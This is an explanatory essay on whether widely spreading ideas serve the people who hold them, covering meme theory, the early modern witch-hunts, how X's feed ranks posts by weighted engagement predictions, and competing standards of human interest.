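# Can the interests of humans and of the ideas that spread among them stay aligned?

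## How ideas spread and how ranking algorithms choose among them

Cultural evolution is the process by which ideas, habits, tunes and techniques become more or less common as people learn them from one another. People often pick up an idea and pass it on because it is useful, true or pleasant, and then its spread is good for them too. But an idea can spread widely without doing much for the people who carry it, and some ideas harm them. People have long asked how closely an idea's spread matches its benefit to them. The question now also involves software, which decides much of what people see and writes some of it.

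### Variation, transmission and selection

Cake recipes are a small example of variation, transmission and selection. Recipes vary because cooks change them, sometimes on purpose and sometimes by misreading a line, so cooks make the same sponge with butter or oil, and with three eggs or four. Transmission happens when cooks learn a recipe from a parent, a neighbour, a cookbook or a video. Selection happens because cooks drop most recipes after one attempt, while a few spread through a whole country. Where all three are present, what a population bakes will change over the years even if nobody plans the change.

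Taste is the obvious reason for a recipe to spread, since someone who enjoyed a slice may ask how to make it. Easy recipes also spread more readily. A cook can explain over the phone how to make a cake with five ingredients and one bowl, whereas a better cake that takes two days and a sugar thermometer tends to stay with the person who invented it. How well a cake photographs mattered little when people got recipes from someone who had eaten the result, but it matters a great deal when a recipe spreads as a picture, because the picture can reach a million people who will never taste the cake.

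Each version of the recipe is a cultural variant, which is an idea, belief, practice, value or piece of media that people can learn from one another and that competes with alternatives. Variants can compete without any hostility. If a cook has time to bake only one cake this week, choosing one recipe means passing over the others. Whoever holds a variant and can pass it on is its host, and a host can be a person, a group or a machine. A variant's cultural fitness is the number of further copies it leaves, regardless of its effect on its hosts. A recipe for a dry cake with spectacular icing may therefore have very high cultural fitness.

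### Where the question comes from

The best-known word for such things is "meme", which the biologist Richard Dawkins coined in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) with a broader meaning than "captioned picture". Most of the book is about genes, which Dawkins treated as replicators, things that make copies of themselves and become common or rare according to how well they do it. Near the end, he proposed that human culture had produced a second kind of replicator. Tunes, catch-phrases, clothes fashions and ways of making pots pass from brain to brain by imitation, much as genes pass from body to body. A meme is a cultural variant considered as something that people copy and that selection favours or eliminates according to how well it copies.

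Dawkins argued that longevity, fecundity and copying-fidelity make memes successful, as they do genes. The longevity of any single copy matters little, since the tune of "Auld Lang Syne" survives the death of any one person who knows it. Fecundity, the rate at which new copies appear, matters far more. Dawkins admitted to being on shaky ground with copying-fidelity, because people who hear an idea usually alter it before they repeat it. It is also unclear how large one meme is, since a symphony might be one or hundreds. Dawkins let convenience decide, so a phrase of Beethoven's Ninth counts as a meme if it is distinctive enough for a broadcaster to use it on its own as a call-sign.

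On this account, memes compete above all for the time and attention of human brains, and after that for radio and television time, billboard space, newspaper columns and library shelves. Dawkins suggested measuring their success by citations for a scientific idea, people whistling in the street for a popular tune, and sales figures for a style of shoe. He called memes "selfish" as a figure of speech, as he had with genes, and whether ideas have interests in any fuller sense is a separate question. His main claim was that a meme's success need not come from any advantage to its hosts' genes. For example, he explained the long survival of belief in a god by its psychological appeal, and did not think this appeal had to have a biological benefit.

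In the 1990s the philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that nothing in meme theory guarantees that the memes that replicate best are also good for the people who carry them. He thought this was the interesting part of the theory.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) asks what might happen to human influence as AI systems take over more of the work that people now do. Its chapter on culture covers beliefs, practices, values and all forms of art and media, which it calls cultural variants, following the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson. Kulveit and colleagues write that some variants, such as recipes and craft skills, spread mostly because they benefit the people and communities that adopt them, while others spread by exploiting psychological weaknesses or by coercion. Both kinds have so far needed human hosts. Kulveit and colleagues suspect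 that this need has kept culture roughly in line with human welfare, and that AI could make culture less dependent on people.

Software had a hand in the selection well before it could write a readable paragraph. The place to see this is the feed.

### How a recommender system builds a feed

A recommender system is software that predicts how a user will respond to items and then orders or selects what the user sees. YouTube, Instagram, TikTok and Amazon all use one. X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it has published much of its code, starting in March 2023. Its "For You" feed has changed a lot since then, but the basic steps have stayed the same, and other large platforms use similar ones.

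**Gathering candidates.** The largest platforms hold hundreds of millions of items. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) explains that no single ranking model can evaluate all of them each time somebody opens the app, so the system first retrieves a manageable pool. In X's 2025 code, which *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced file by file, the pool holds about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. To choose posts from strangers, the 2026 version turns the user's history and each post into lists of numbers. It multiplies the user's list by each post's list entry by entry, adds up the results, and keeps the posts with the highest totals. Filters remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked accounts and, in the 2025 code, posts more than 48 hours old.

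**Predicting reactions.** For each remaining post, a model estimates how likely the user is to take various actions. The description that X (2026) published with its code lists fifteen, including liking, replying, reposting, clicking, watching a video and "dwelling", which means pausing on a post while scrolling. Four are signs of displeasure, such as blocking the author or reporting the post. The model learns from records of what users did with earlier posts, not from hand-written rules about what makes a post likeable. X reports that it has removed every hand-made feature from the system and relies on the model to determine relevance.

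Platforms record clicks, replies, shares, watch time and similar behaviour, collectively called engagement, and use it both to train a ranking system and to judge how well it works. Around 2011 and 2012, YouTube shifted its main target from clicks to watch time and session length. Gamba and colleagues find two explanations in circulation, and both can be true. One is that clicks had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, so watch time may have been a better sign that viewers found a video worth finishing. The other is that watch time converts more directly into advertising. X's list of predicted behaviours has grown in a similar direction. When the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan examined the 2023 release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, dwelling, or pausing on a post, did not appear to be among the predictions. He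 was glad, because people also pause on things they would never choose to share.

**Combining the predictions.** The system now has to turn the separate estimates for each post into one number. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here each p is the predicted chance of one kind of reaction, and the matching w is the weight the platform gives that reaction. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, so a post that will probably annoy the user ranks lower. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give some of the weights from 2023 as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. When X published its working weights in August 2026, the weight for a reply had dropped to 5.0. In the same release, copying a post's link had 40 times the weight of a like, according to a Russian news report by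 Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*.

A small calculation shows how much these numbers matter. It compares two posts about cake, one an attractive photograph and the other a claim that butter ruins a sponge. The probabilities below are invented, a like has a weight of 0.5 throughout, and all other reactions are left out.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 5.0 |
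|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a layer cake | 20% | 0.2% | 0.127 | 0.110 |
| "Butter ruins a sponge" | 4% | 1.5% | 0.223 | 0.095 |

For the same posts and the same user, the quarrel about butter ranks first by a wide margin with the older reply weight, but the photograph ranks first with the newer one. Li and Gao distinguish estimating how people will react, which is a forecasting task, from deciding what each reaction is worth, which is a judgement the platform makes. Platforms revise that judgement often, and Narayanan pointed out that Twitter stored its weights separately from the code for this reason.

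Companies tune their feeds for outcomes such as session length, engagement and return visits, according to another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They do so because these outcomes measure the attention they can sell to advertisers.

**Ordering the feed.** The system adjusts the posts' scores, then sorts the posts by score. It lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author so that one account does not fill the screen. The default settings in the 2025 code also multiply a post's score by 0.75 if it comes from a stranger and by 0.75 again if it is a reply, so a stranger's reply keeps about 56 per cent of its original score. The highest-scoring posts go into the feed along with advertisements and suggested accounts to follow.

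**Retraining.** The platform records what happens as the user scrolls and uses those records in the next round of training, after which the model makes somewhat different predictions. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) lists how often platforms retrain their models among the things that researchers would need to know and cannot find out.

In 2023 Twitter's ranking code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan warned that the effect on their reach could be smaller or larger than the multiplier, because reach depends on how users respond to what they see and how the system responds to them.

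Amplification is the extra exposure that a ranking algorithm gives an item compared with a stated baseline. Without the baseline, the word has no definite meaning. Pedreschi and colleagues recount that Twitter once kept a group of users on a feed that showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first, while others received the personalised feed. Researchers could then compare how widely political messages spread under each. Even a newest-first feed is not neutral, because it favours people who post often and people who post when their followers are awake.

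### Two loops

The system learns from behaviour that it has influenced, which creates a feedback loop. Suppose someone lingers over a few pictures of layer cakes. The model raises its estimate of their interest in layer cakes, and the system shows more of them. The user now sees fewer plain sponges and so has fewer chances to linger over one. When the platform retrains the model, the data contain many layer cakes, partly because the user likes them and partly because the system showed them. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a potentially endless loop in which users' choices produce the data, the data shape the system, and the system influences the next choices. The loop may also affect users' interests. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) treats future interests as partly a product of what the system recommends now.

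The other loop runs through the people who make content. They can see which of their posts do well and have reasons to make more like them. A baker who needs the income will notice that tall cakes bring in viewers, and may stop filming flat ones. Some creators also study the ranking itself. Bekavac and Mayer mention a genre of informal posts that try to reverse-engineer X's algorithm to reach more people. Two weeks after X released its weights in August 2026, the music trade site Hypebot published a guide for musicians and marketers, Houghton (2026), *X Opens Algorithm*, on what the code meant for native video, reply loops and posts with links. Gamba and colleagues note that ranking also governs which creators are viable, so it affects who can afford to continue.

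In the cake example, the loop through makers changes the variation, meaning which recipes people write and film. The loop through users changes the selection, because it affects what people see and perhaps what they come to like. Some AI systems now write recipes and pass them on, so they take part in every stage of the process.

All of this could leave people better or worse off. A feed may bring a cook an excellent recipe that no neighbour could have shared, from a stranger on another continent, but also a hundred cakes that look marvellous and have little flavour. Alignment here means the degree to which the cultural variants that spread most are also those that serve people, by some stated standard. The question is whether the variants that spread will continue to serve people, and what could stop them from doing so.

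## What it means for an idea to have interests

When Dawkins called memes selfish, he was making a claim about how to explain them. Some features of an idea are common today because earlier versions with those features left more copies than versions without them. As shorthand, we can say that such a feature is good for the idea. An idea's interests, in this sense, are whatever raises its cultural fitness. A recipe, tune or belief can have such interests without having a mind or wanting anything. *'Viral' Hunts?* (2019), by Hofhuis and Boudry, a historian and a philosopher, quotes Dawkins's suggestion that a cultural trait may have its present form "simply because it is advantageous to itself".

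DeLancey's lecture notes, *Some Thoughts on Millikan's Varieties of Meaning*, give a stricter definition from the philosophy of biology: the function of a structure S is to do f if and only if S does f and S exists because it does f. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped, so pumping is the function and the noise is a by-product. Only the second condition excludes the noise, and it is a claim about history that can turn out to be false. If the recipe for the dry cake with the spectacular icing is still around because people kept passing on photographs of it, the function of the icing is to get photographed, even if every baker believes it is there for the taste. If the recipe is still around because people like eating the icing, getting photographed is not its function.

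### Who benefits?

In *The Evolution of Culture*, Dennett recommends that anyone who studies culture ask "cui bono?", or "who benefits?", as lawyers do when looking for a culprit. The usual answer is that people benefit. Historians and anthropologists have tended to treat cultural items as goods that people own, trade and look after, and Dennett thinks this works well for wagons, pasta and chocolate cake recipes. On this view, somebody's preferences explain the spread of Coca-Cola around the world. More and more people must prefer to buy a Coke, and if advertising fooled them, the advertisers benefited.

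Dennett's counterexample is an ant that climbs a stalk of grass and gains nothing from it. The ant climbs because a tiny parasitic worm, the lancet fluke, has invaded its brain. The fluke has to reach a sheep's intestines to reproduce, and a grazing sheep is more likely to swallow an ant at the top of a stalk. A biologist who asked only what the ant gained would never work out why it climbs. Dennett thinks ideas may drive some human behaviour in the same way.

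Dennett leaves open how much of it is like this. He takes three categories from biology: parasites, which lower their host's fitness, commensals, which don't affect it, and mutualists, which raise it. He expects memes to come in all three kinds, spread along a continuum, and doubts that any practical test could find the exact point where benefit turns into harm. He offers the meme's-eye view as a way to compare explanations, including the ordinary ones in which people invent things, like them and pass them on. It adds the possibility that people spread a cultural item even when they are unaware of it, indifferent to it or firmly opposed to it.

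"Fitness" in these definitions means genetic fitness, which is an odd measure of what is good for somebody. Dennett's own example is the sweet tooth. Recipes, crops and trade routes have grown up around people's innate liking for sugar, and he thinks the net effect on human genetic fitness has probably been quite negative. By that measure sweet food leans towards parasitism, but many of the people eating it would call it a benefit. The three words are more useful if they refer to benefit and harm to people by some stated standard, though choosing that standard is a large question.

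### Blackmore's meme machines

In *The meme's eye view*, the psychologist Susan Blackmore goes much further than Dennett. She concludes that memes are replicators because they vary, pass from person to person and compete. Since she holds that replicators are the ultimate beneficiaries of any evolutionary process, she reasons that culture must in the end benefit memes, and that people are the machinery that copies them. She even regards the self as a complex of memes that exists for the sake of their replication.

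Blackmore's boldest claim is that the human brain evolved primarily for the benefit of memes. The brain is roughly three times as large as expected for an ape of our size, uses a great deal of energy and makes birth dangerous. Blackmore suggests that once our ancestors could imitate, the best imitators did well because they picked up useful skills. Other people then benefited from copying the best imitators and perhaps from mating with them. But along with toolmaking, they copied songs, dances and head-dresses that were merely catchy. Genes for copying whatever was popular spread, and brains grew. Blackmore calls this process memetic drive.

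The anthropologist Francisco Gil-White (2008), in *Let the meme be (a meme)*, points out that genes code for the design of the brain, and that a gene for a different brain spreads only if its carriers leave more descendants. Memes can affect which genes those are. If groups whose members punish selfishness crowd out other groups, learning the local rules slowly becomes a disadvantage everywhere, and genes that make the rules easy to learn will spread. But memes can favour a gene in this way only where the meme and the gene do well together. Gil-White seems to be right, and Blackmore's story depends on the same point, since her good imitators survive better than their neighbours. She also concedes that she may have over-emphasised useless and dangerous memes. In a more moderate passage, she compares the brain to an immune system because it has to tell useful ideas from invaders.

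The step from "replicator" to "beneficiary" is also a problem, because anything that spreads can be said to benefit from spreading. This is as true of a good fishhook as of a superstition, so it does not help to tell them apart. DeLancey asks why, if a meme's purpose is to get itself reproduced, that purpose alone does not explain every meme.

### Millikan's challenge

The philosopher Ruth Millikan has no objection to memes as such. Millikan (2021), in *On the Rumored Takeover by the Genes and the Memes*, counts proverbs, techniques and forms of grammar among them. Nor does she object to purposes without a mind. Trakakis, in *Varieties of Meaning*, a review of her 2004 book of that title, explains that she puts the purpose of the eye-blink reflex on an equal footing with a person's conscious intention not to blink. Her doubt is whether memes have any purposes left over once people and genes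 have had theirs. The argument can be set out in steps:

1. The purpose of a thing is the effect that explains why it went on being reproduced.
2. Memes reproduce only when people copy them, and people do this with mental mechanisms such as imitation, conformity and learning from results.
3. Natural selection shaped those mechanisms because they served people's genes, and people use them in pursuit of their own aims.
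4. So the effects that explain why people copy a meme will normally be effects that people wanted or that served their genes.
5. The mechanisms sometimes misfire, and people then copy things that do nothing for them. But misfires are accidents, and there is no reason to think that they systematically give memes purposes of another kind.

The purposes of people and of their genes therefore together explain everything there is to explain, so attributing purposes to the meme itself adds nothing.

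This argument is convincing for most of culture. People copy a better fishhook because they want fish, and the way the hook catches fish explains its shape. The shape also helps the hook get copied, but pointing this out explains nothing more. The argument is open to challenge on its claim about accidents. An opponent needs a case in which the accidents added up, so that an idea gradually acquired features that made it spread but that nobody intended or benefited from.

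Boudry and Hofhuis (2018), in *Parasites of the Mind*, say that talk of selfish memes is vacuous until somebody meets the challenge. They reject what they call panmemetics, the view that human culture consists entirely of selfish agents. They also reject the more reasonable proposal that a cultural parasite is any item of culture that is biologically maladaptive, because it is too broad. It would include contraception, for example, which people use precisely because they want fewer children. An idea that serves its hosts' purposes at the expense of their genes has not subverted the hosts. Boudry and Hofhuis keep the word "parasite" for certain systems of false belief, such as witchcraft, that cultural evolution has shaped and that work against the interests of the people who hold them.

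### The witch-hunts

Between about 1430 and 1750, Europeans killed tens of thousands of people as witches. Belief in harmful magic was much older, but a new cluster of beliefs appeared in rudimentary form in the western Alps in the fifteenth century and then spread across the continent. Historians call it the cumulative concept of witchcraft.

In this cluster of ideas, the Devil seduced people, especially women, and gave them the power to cause disease, kill livestock and ruin harvests. Witches could therefore be blamed for almost any misfortune, and the cold decades of the Little Ice Age brought many. Witches also met at night for the sabbat, where they worshipped the Devil and received instructions. Every witch must therefore know other witches, which gave interrogators a reason to demand names. Because witches could fly to the sabbat on goats, pitchforks or broomsticks, a suspect might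 name somebody in a distant town, and the hunt could spread there. And because all this happened in secret, jurists treated witchcraft as an exceptional crime to which the usual limits on torture did not apply. Tortured suspects confessed, and in their confessions they named more people.

The same beliefs were hard to refute. If no reliable witness had ever seen a sabbat, believers could answer that the meetings were secret. Suspects under torture gave the answers that their interrogators' questions suggested, and each confession looked like fresh evidence. If the hail returned after an execution, believers could conclude that other witches were still at large.

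Hofhuis and Boudry follow one outbreak of witch trials in and around the German city of Trier around 1590. After a long spell of bad weather, trials began in the nearby countryside, and suspects were soon naming people in the city. A young boy described visits to the sabbat and said whom he had seen there. Frightened investigators lowered their standards of proof. In earlier trials, inquisitors were usually satisfied with up to 20 accomplices from a suspect, but here one suspect named 60. Hundreds of people were burned at the stake, including Dietrich Flade, the president of the university, who had supervised witch trials himself.

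Hardly anyone seems to have gained much from this. A few people may have profited from confiscated property, but fear broke up friendships and families, the authorities put their own positions at risk, and Protestants used the trials to discredit a Catholic city. Within a few decades, the keepers of the city's own records were looking back on the trials with anguish. The ideas behind the trials, however, did very well. News sheets, sermons and treatises carried the story through Germany and beyond, and Peter Binsfeld, a bishop who had taken part, wrote a widely used book on how to prosecute witches. Large sabbats, child witnesses and weak standards of proof, which had been peculiar to the Trier region, became a model for other places, and hunts on a similar scale followed in Ellwangen, Bamberg, Eichstätt and Würzburg.

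Other versions of the beliefs spread less. In the province of Holland, people gave little thought to the sabbat, and those who believed in it tended to imagine a few witches at a modest dance nearby. Trials there seldom went beyond a few executions, and small trials made little news. Hofhuis and Boudry argue that the cluster of beliefs formed over many rounds of hunts. Ideas that happened to set off larger hunts got more publicity, people elsewhere adopted them, and the next hunts started from those ideas.

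If that is right, nobody had to design the witch hunts, though scholars have often suspected that somebody did. The anthropologist Marvin Harris thought the system too well designed to be an accident and proposed that the rich had used it to deflect the anger of the poor. Others have pointed to the clergy, to city elites, to men who wanted to keep women subordinate, and to persecutors who were after money. Hofhuis and Boudry reply that the surviving documents show people who were truly afraid. Misogyny was essential to the hunts, but about a quarter of the victims were men and many of the accusers were women. The property of the dead rarely reached the persecutors, and trials were expensive. Hunts also usually made tension in a community much worse, though some anthropologists supposed that they relieved it.

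Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican friar, published the *Hammer of Witches* in 1487 to persuade others to take up witch-hunting. The book mentions the sabbat only in passing, although the notion already existed, and a long lull in persecutions followed. Hofhuis and Boudry suspect that Kramer did not realise how useful the sabbat would be.

This argument rests on historical cases. Nobody has counted the versions of the belief and measured how many copies each one left, and Trier and Holland differed in much besides their ideas about sabbats. The reason given for ruling out chance, that the beliefs were too well adapted to persecution, also relies on hindsight. But the case bears directly on Millikan's step about accidents. The persecutors' purpose, to protect their communities, explains why they hunted witches but not why the version with large sabbats beat the version with a small dance, because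 neither protected anybody. The two versions differed in the size and fame of the trials they produced.

A defender of Millikan could answer that people have sound biological reasons to pay attention to large threats, and that this is why the more frightening version spread. This may well be partly true, but it explains less well why the weak standards of proof spread. Those standards make a dull story, yet other courts adopted them because the most famous hunts had used them.

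### Dennett's reply

Dennett (2018), in *Comment on Boudry*, accepts nearly all of this and admits he never answered Millikan directly. His answer begins with the gap between what an organism pursues and what serves its genes. Animals do not calculate their genetic fitness but follow rougher guides, such as sweetness or comfort, which usually serve it. When a guide misleads an animal, it will work hard at something that does its genes no good, and a parasite can evolve to exploit this. Natural selection favoured flukes that caused the ant's climb, so the climb is not an accident. Flukes and viruses evolve such tricks without understanding anything, and Dennett sees no reason why memes could not do the same.

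Dennett also concedes that there need not be a "science of memetics", just as biologists use the concept of a predator without having founded a science of predators. He grants that the meme's-eye view is often of little use for modern culture, because people design so much of it deliberately. But he dislikes the term "panmemetics" because it seems to exempt designed ideas from selection altogether. Cattle, for example, are still ultimately subject to natural selection even though breeders redesign them.

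The reply shows that memes with purposes of their own are possible, but not how common they are. Flukes, however, pass on their genes with very few errors, which allows small improvements to accumulate over many generations. If people garble every idea they repeat, it is not obvious that a meme could acquire a trick as elaborate as the fluke's.

### Copying or rebuilding?

Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, think that copying accounts for only part of how culture spreads. A child who learns the word "dog" can imitate its sound but not its meaning, because nobody can see or hear a meaning. When an adult says "what a nice dog!" as they both look at a terrier, the child has to work out that the word covers poodles but not cats. Similarly, a student who sees a spelling mistake on the board will often write the correct spelling in their notes,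 and an experienced cook adjusts a new recipe to taste from the start.

On this view, ideas stay stable because different minds rebuild them in similar ways. People's versions converge on certain forms, which Claidière and colleagues call "attractors". Children hear "red" applied to many shades, but human colour vision makes one region of the spectrum stand out, so they end up with much the same idea of a typical red. No region stands out in this way for "crimson" or "indigo", so people's ideas of them vary more. Selection among copies is then a special case of attraction, and memes in Dawkins's sense, which replicate as genes do, are an even narrower one.

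Dan Sperber, one of the three, had earlier made the objection using numbers, in a passage Gil-White quotes. A gene might mutate once in a million copies, so even weak selection can have large effects over time. But if ideas change at nearly every retelling, selection may have nothing stable to act on.

Gil-White accepts the premise but calls replication "a red herring". He imagines that Bob has the most admired serve in tennis. Everybody tries to copy it, but nobody does so exactly. Most attempts are a little worse, a few are better, and one of the better ones becomes the next model. Serves therefore improve over the years without exact replication. If the errors lean in one direction, perhaps because a weaker movement feels more natural, progress slows, but it stops only if the pull is so strong that practically nobody improves on the model. Researchers have to find out for each kind of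 idea whether the pull is that strong. It may also be enough for part of an idea to stay stable. People change most of the details when they retell a story but often keep its basic plot.

Printed questions and torture helped keep witchcraft beliefs stable without anyone needing a good memory. Hofhuis and Boudry cite the historian Brian Levack, who describes inquisitors taking their questions from manuals and adding something of their own or from the case at hand, which then supplied material for new manuals.

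Gil-White has a different and perhaps more damaging objection to selfish memes, which is that people often adopt an idea because of who holds it or how many people hold it. If Bob wears leather trousers, his admirers may buy them too, and if the whole class wears them, the last pupil will probably give in. The trousers need no special features for this to happen. A harmful idea can therefore become common because a famous person happened to hold it, without its content having evolved to do anything. Gil-White thinks that only rather specialised memes are selfish in Dawkins's sense. Boudry and Hofhuis defend the meme's-eye view but also apply it only to a limited class of ideas, so the two sides are closer than they seem.

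If Sperber and his colleagues are right about most of culture, "the interests of an idea" will often be shorthand for what human minds tend to rebuild and human societies tend to imitate. An idea could still spread without doing good. A rumour that each teller makes slightly more alarming can reach a whole town and do great damage, even if no two people tell it in the same words. The tellers' minds and whom they listen to would explain the damage, without any need to suppose that the rumour had evolved to spread.

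### Four cases

Dennett's test case is E=mc². Physicists pass it on because it is true and they need it, and the same goes for many equations the public has never heard of. He contrasts it with A=bc⁵, a nonsense formula that he expects to leave a few thousand copies, mostly electronic ones of his own article. But E=mc² also appears on T-shirts, where it is probably a harmless commensal. Most of the wearers have only the vaguest idea what it means, yet Newton's F=ma does not appear on T-shirts. Dennett thinks explaining this requires the meme's-eye view, but that is doubtful. E=mc² is short, Einstein is famous, and the wearer wants to look clever or amuse somebody. Gil-White's point about prestige and Millikan's point about people's purposes together seem enough to explain it.

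A chain letter is a much better candidate for having interests. It tells readers to send out copies, promising good luck if they do and threatening bad luck if they do not. Blackmore, following Dawkins, describes some religions as "copy-me" instructions with threats and promises attached, and that description fits a chain letter exactly, whether or not it fits religions. People copy the letter word for word, so the objection about rebuilding hardly applies. They do so to avoid bad luck, but the letter does not help them avoid it. The remaining doubt is about where the threat came from. If one person wrote it to make the letter spread, human design explains it. If the threat grew more effective as people altered the letter and the versions with weaker threats died out, then the letter has interests in the full sense. Either way it is a parasite, though usually a mild one, since its hosts lose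 only some postage and worry a little.

The word "dog" spreads because both speaker and listener gain when they understand each other. Trakakis reports that Millikan sees social coordination as the underlying function of memes in general, and words fit this account very well. A word that stopped helping people understand one another would soon fall out of use. "Dog" is a mutualist, and its interests match its users' so closely that there is little reason to mention them separately.

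A single accusation of witchcraft is easy to explain by what people wanted. One villager bore a grudge against another family, or was afraid for the cattle. A suspect under torture gave a name because the interrogator demanded one and the pain was unbearable. Millikan's account covers all of these cases, but it less easily explains why each accusation led to several more. Fear, malice or pain may explain every accusation in Trier without explaining why there were so many. To explain the number, we also need the sabbat, the night flights and the rules on torture. These beliefs persisted and spread partly because of the hunts they caused, and they are the best candidate among the four for an idea with interests opposed to those of its hosts.

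## Which human interests count, and who judges when values change

Genetic fitness is one standard for deciding whether an idea is a parasite or a mutualist. At least four others are in common use, and they often give different results for the same idea.

### Five standards

An idea serves people's genetic fitness if it helps them leave more descendants. It serves their present desires if it gets them what they want now. It serves their well-being if it makes their lives go better, including their health and happiness, whether or not they wanted what brought the improvement. It serves their reflective values if it advances what they would still value after thinking it over with knowledge of the facts. It serves the good of a group, such as a family, town or nation, if the group does better when its members hold the idea, even if some of them lose by it.

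The table gives rough verdicts on three cases. A reader may well dispute some of them.

| Standard | Recipes for very sweet food | Contraception | Religious celibacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic fitness | Probably harmful | Harmful | Harmful, unless relatives gain a great deal |
| Present desires | Beneficial | Beneficial | Often harmful |
| Well-being | Pleasure now, illness later | Mostly beneficial | Varies with the person |
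| Values endorsed on reflection | Often harmful | Beneficial to people who want fewer children | Beneficial to a committed monk |
| Good of a group | Harmful if others pay for the illness | Disputed | Beneficial if celibates teach or nurse |

Celibacy's effects vary the most from one kind of interest to another. It is about as bad for a monk's genetic fitness as a nonlethal idea can be, and it often frustrates his desires. Yet he may consider his vow the best decision of his life, and the town may gain a teacher who has no children to feed. Contraception is hardest to judge at the level of the group, where the economist Robin Hanson gives great weight to which lineages will survive.

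For many ideas, the choice of standard hardly matters. *Memes and the Exploitation of Imagination* (Dennett, 1990) lists writing, calendars, returnable bottles and *The Marriage of Figaro* among the memes that are good for us, and anti-semitism and the hijacking of airliners among the pernicious ones. Dennett names no standard, and most readers won't need one to agree. The choice matters more for ideas like the three in the table, and there are a lot of those.

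### Leash or launching pad

Genetic fitness might matter even for people who don't care about it, if genes limit what people can come to value. The biologist E. O. Wilson claimed in 1978 that "the genes hold culture on a leash". He allowed that the leash was very long, but thought that values would inevitably be constrained by their effects on the human gene pool.

Dennett replies that the genes are more like a launching pad, from which people can get almost anywhere. He imagines a woman whose sweet tooth leads her to buy a cookbook. The cookbook inspires her to enrol in a cookery course, which is so badly organised that she starts a student protest. The protest succeeds, somebody invites her to lead a movement for educational reform, and she decides she needs a law degree. Each new goal builds on a preference she already had, but the last one has nothing to do with sugar. Biologists can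 explain why there will probably never be flying horses or spiders the size of whales, but Dennett knows of no similar argument that rules out any way of life.

He concedes that some ways of life would eventually cause any population that adopted them to die out. But that takes many generations, and people can take up an idea in an afternoon. Wilson could accept the whole story of the cookbook and still point out that lineages that stray too far disappear. So the two disagree less than their metaphors suggest, and much of their remaining disagreement is about time. Selection that takes centuries to act does little to keep ideas aligned with the interests of the people who hold them now.

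Dennett thinks all these borrowed goals eventually produce a new kind of beneficiary. He notes that people, unlike salmon or bears, acquire interests directly opposed to their genetic interests. If he is right, the beneficiary can be a person, and not only that person's genes or memes.

### Stanovich's rebellion

Dawkins ended the first edition of *The Selfish Gene* by claiming that people, alone on earth, can rebel against their genes and their memes. The cognitive scientist Keith Stanovich took up this idea in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004). He deliberately calls people "robots" and "vehicles", hoping the insult will spur them to reform how they think. To him, rebelling means understanding where our goals came from and then setting our own.

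Blackmore's review of *The Robot's Rebellion* explains how Stanovich thinks this is possible. A bacterium's genes can specify its behaviour almost move by move. Longer-lived and more complex animals need more freedom, much as a robot on Mars does. Signals take too long to arrive for engineers to steer the robot by hand, so they give it general goals and enough intelligence to manage alone. It may then do things its builders would not have chosen. People have automatic responses, such as hunger and sexual desire, but they can also reason about them and overrule them. Stanovich thinks they can treat memes in the same way. He separates the memes people absorb without thinking, such as a childhood religion or a teenage fashion, from those they examine before accepting.

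One test is whether people want to have the wants they have. Metapsychology's review of *The Robot's Rebellion* gives the example of someone who wants a second piece of chocolate cake but may decide on reflection that it would be better not to want it.

Reflection can support gut feeling. Huckleberry Finn wants to help his friend Jim escape from slavery but feels guilty, because the people he grew up among taught him that helping a slave escape was wrong. Stanovich wants him to follow his feelings of friendship, and blames the guilt on memes he has never examined.

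Blackmore admires Stanovich's book but asks why this reasoning should serve the individual. Someone could reason just as carefully and give priority to the whole ecosystem, the survival of human genes, or great science and literature. She also believes there is no inner self to do the rebelling. Her question is a good one, but it matters less if we only want to know whether ideas serve people, since people can suffer or flourish with or without inner selves. It does expose a gap, because nobody can reflect without using some values. By her account, Stanovich admits that no neutral standpoint exists. He describes a kind of bootstrapping, in which people use some of their goals to revise others.

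### When ideas change the standard

People judge ideas using values, many of which they got from earlier ideas. An idea that spreads widely may therefore change the values people later use to judge it. If it does, their approval is weak evidence that the idea is good for them, because they might have come to approve of it even if it wasn't.

Dennett once caught himself humming "It Takes Two to Tango", a tune he had never chosen or admired. That case is easy to judge, because the tune had got into his head without improving his opinion of it. But he argues that good taste is made of memes too. Concepts such as good, truth and beauty are among the most entrenched memes people have, and the independent mind that defends itself against foreign ideas "is a myth". He therefore thinks Dawkins's call to rebellion somewhat overstated the case. He also points out that some ideas weaken the checks that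 might have stopped them. Faith can discourage the critical judgement that might reject it, and a conspiracy theorist can explain missing evidence by citing the conspirators' power.

This doesn't make all approval worthless. People learn arithmetic from others and can still use it to catch a mistake in a bill. An idea also rarely changes all of a person's values at once, so the person can use the unchanged ones to check it. This seems to be what Stanovich's bootstrapping amounts to. The argument is strongest when an idea changes much of what people value and the only evidence for it is its converts' approval. The persecutors in Trier approved of the witch trials partly because of what they had come to believe about witches, so their approval wasn't evidence that those beliefs were good for the city.

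### A formal version

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) state the problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made one after another. At each step, a system observes the world in a state s and takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and the system receives a reward R(s, a, s′). The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total reward. In AI alignment research, the reward represents what a person wants and normally stays fixed.

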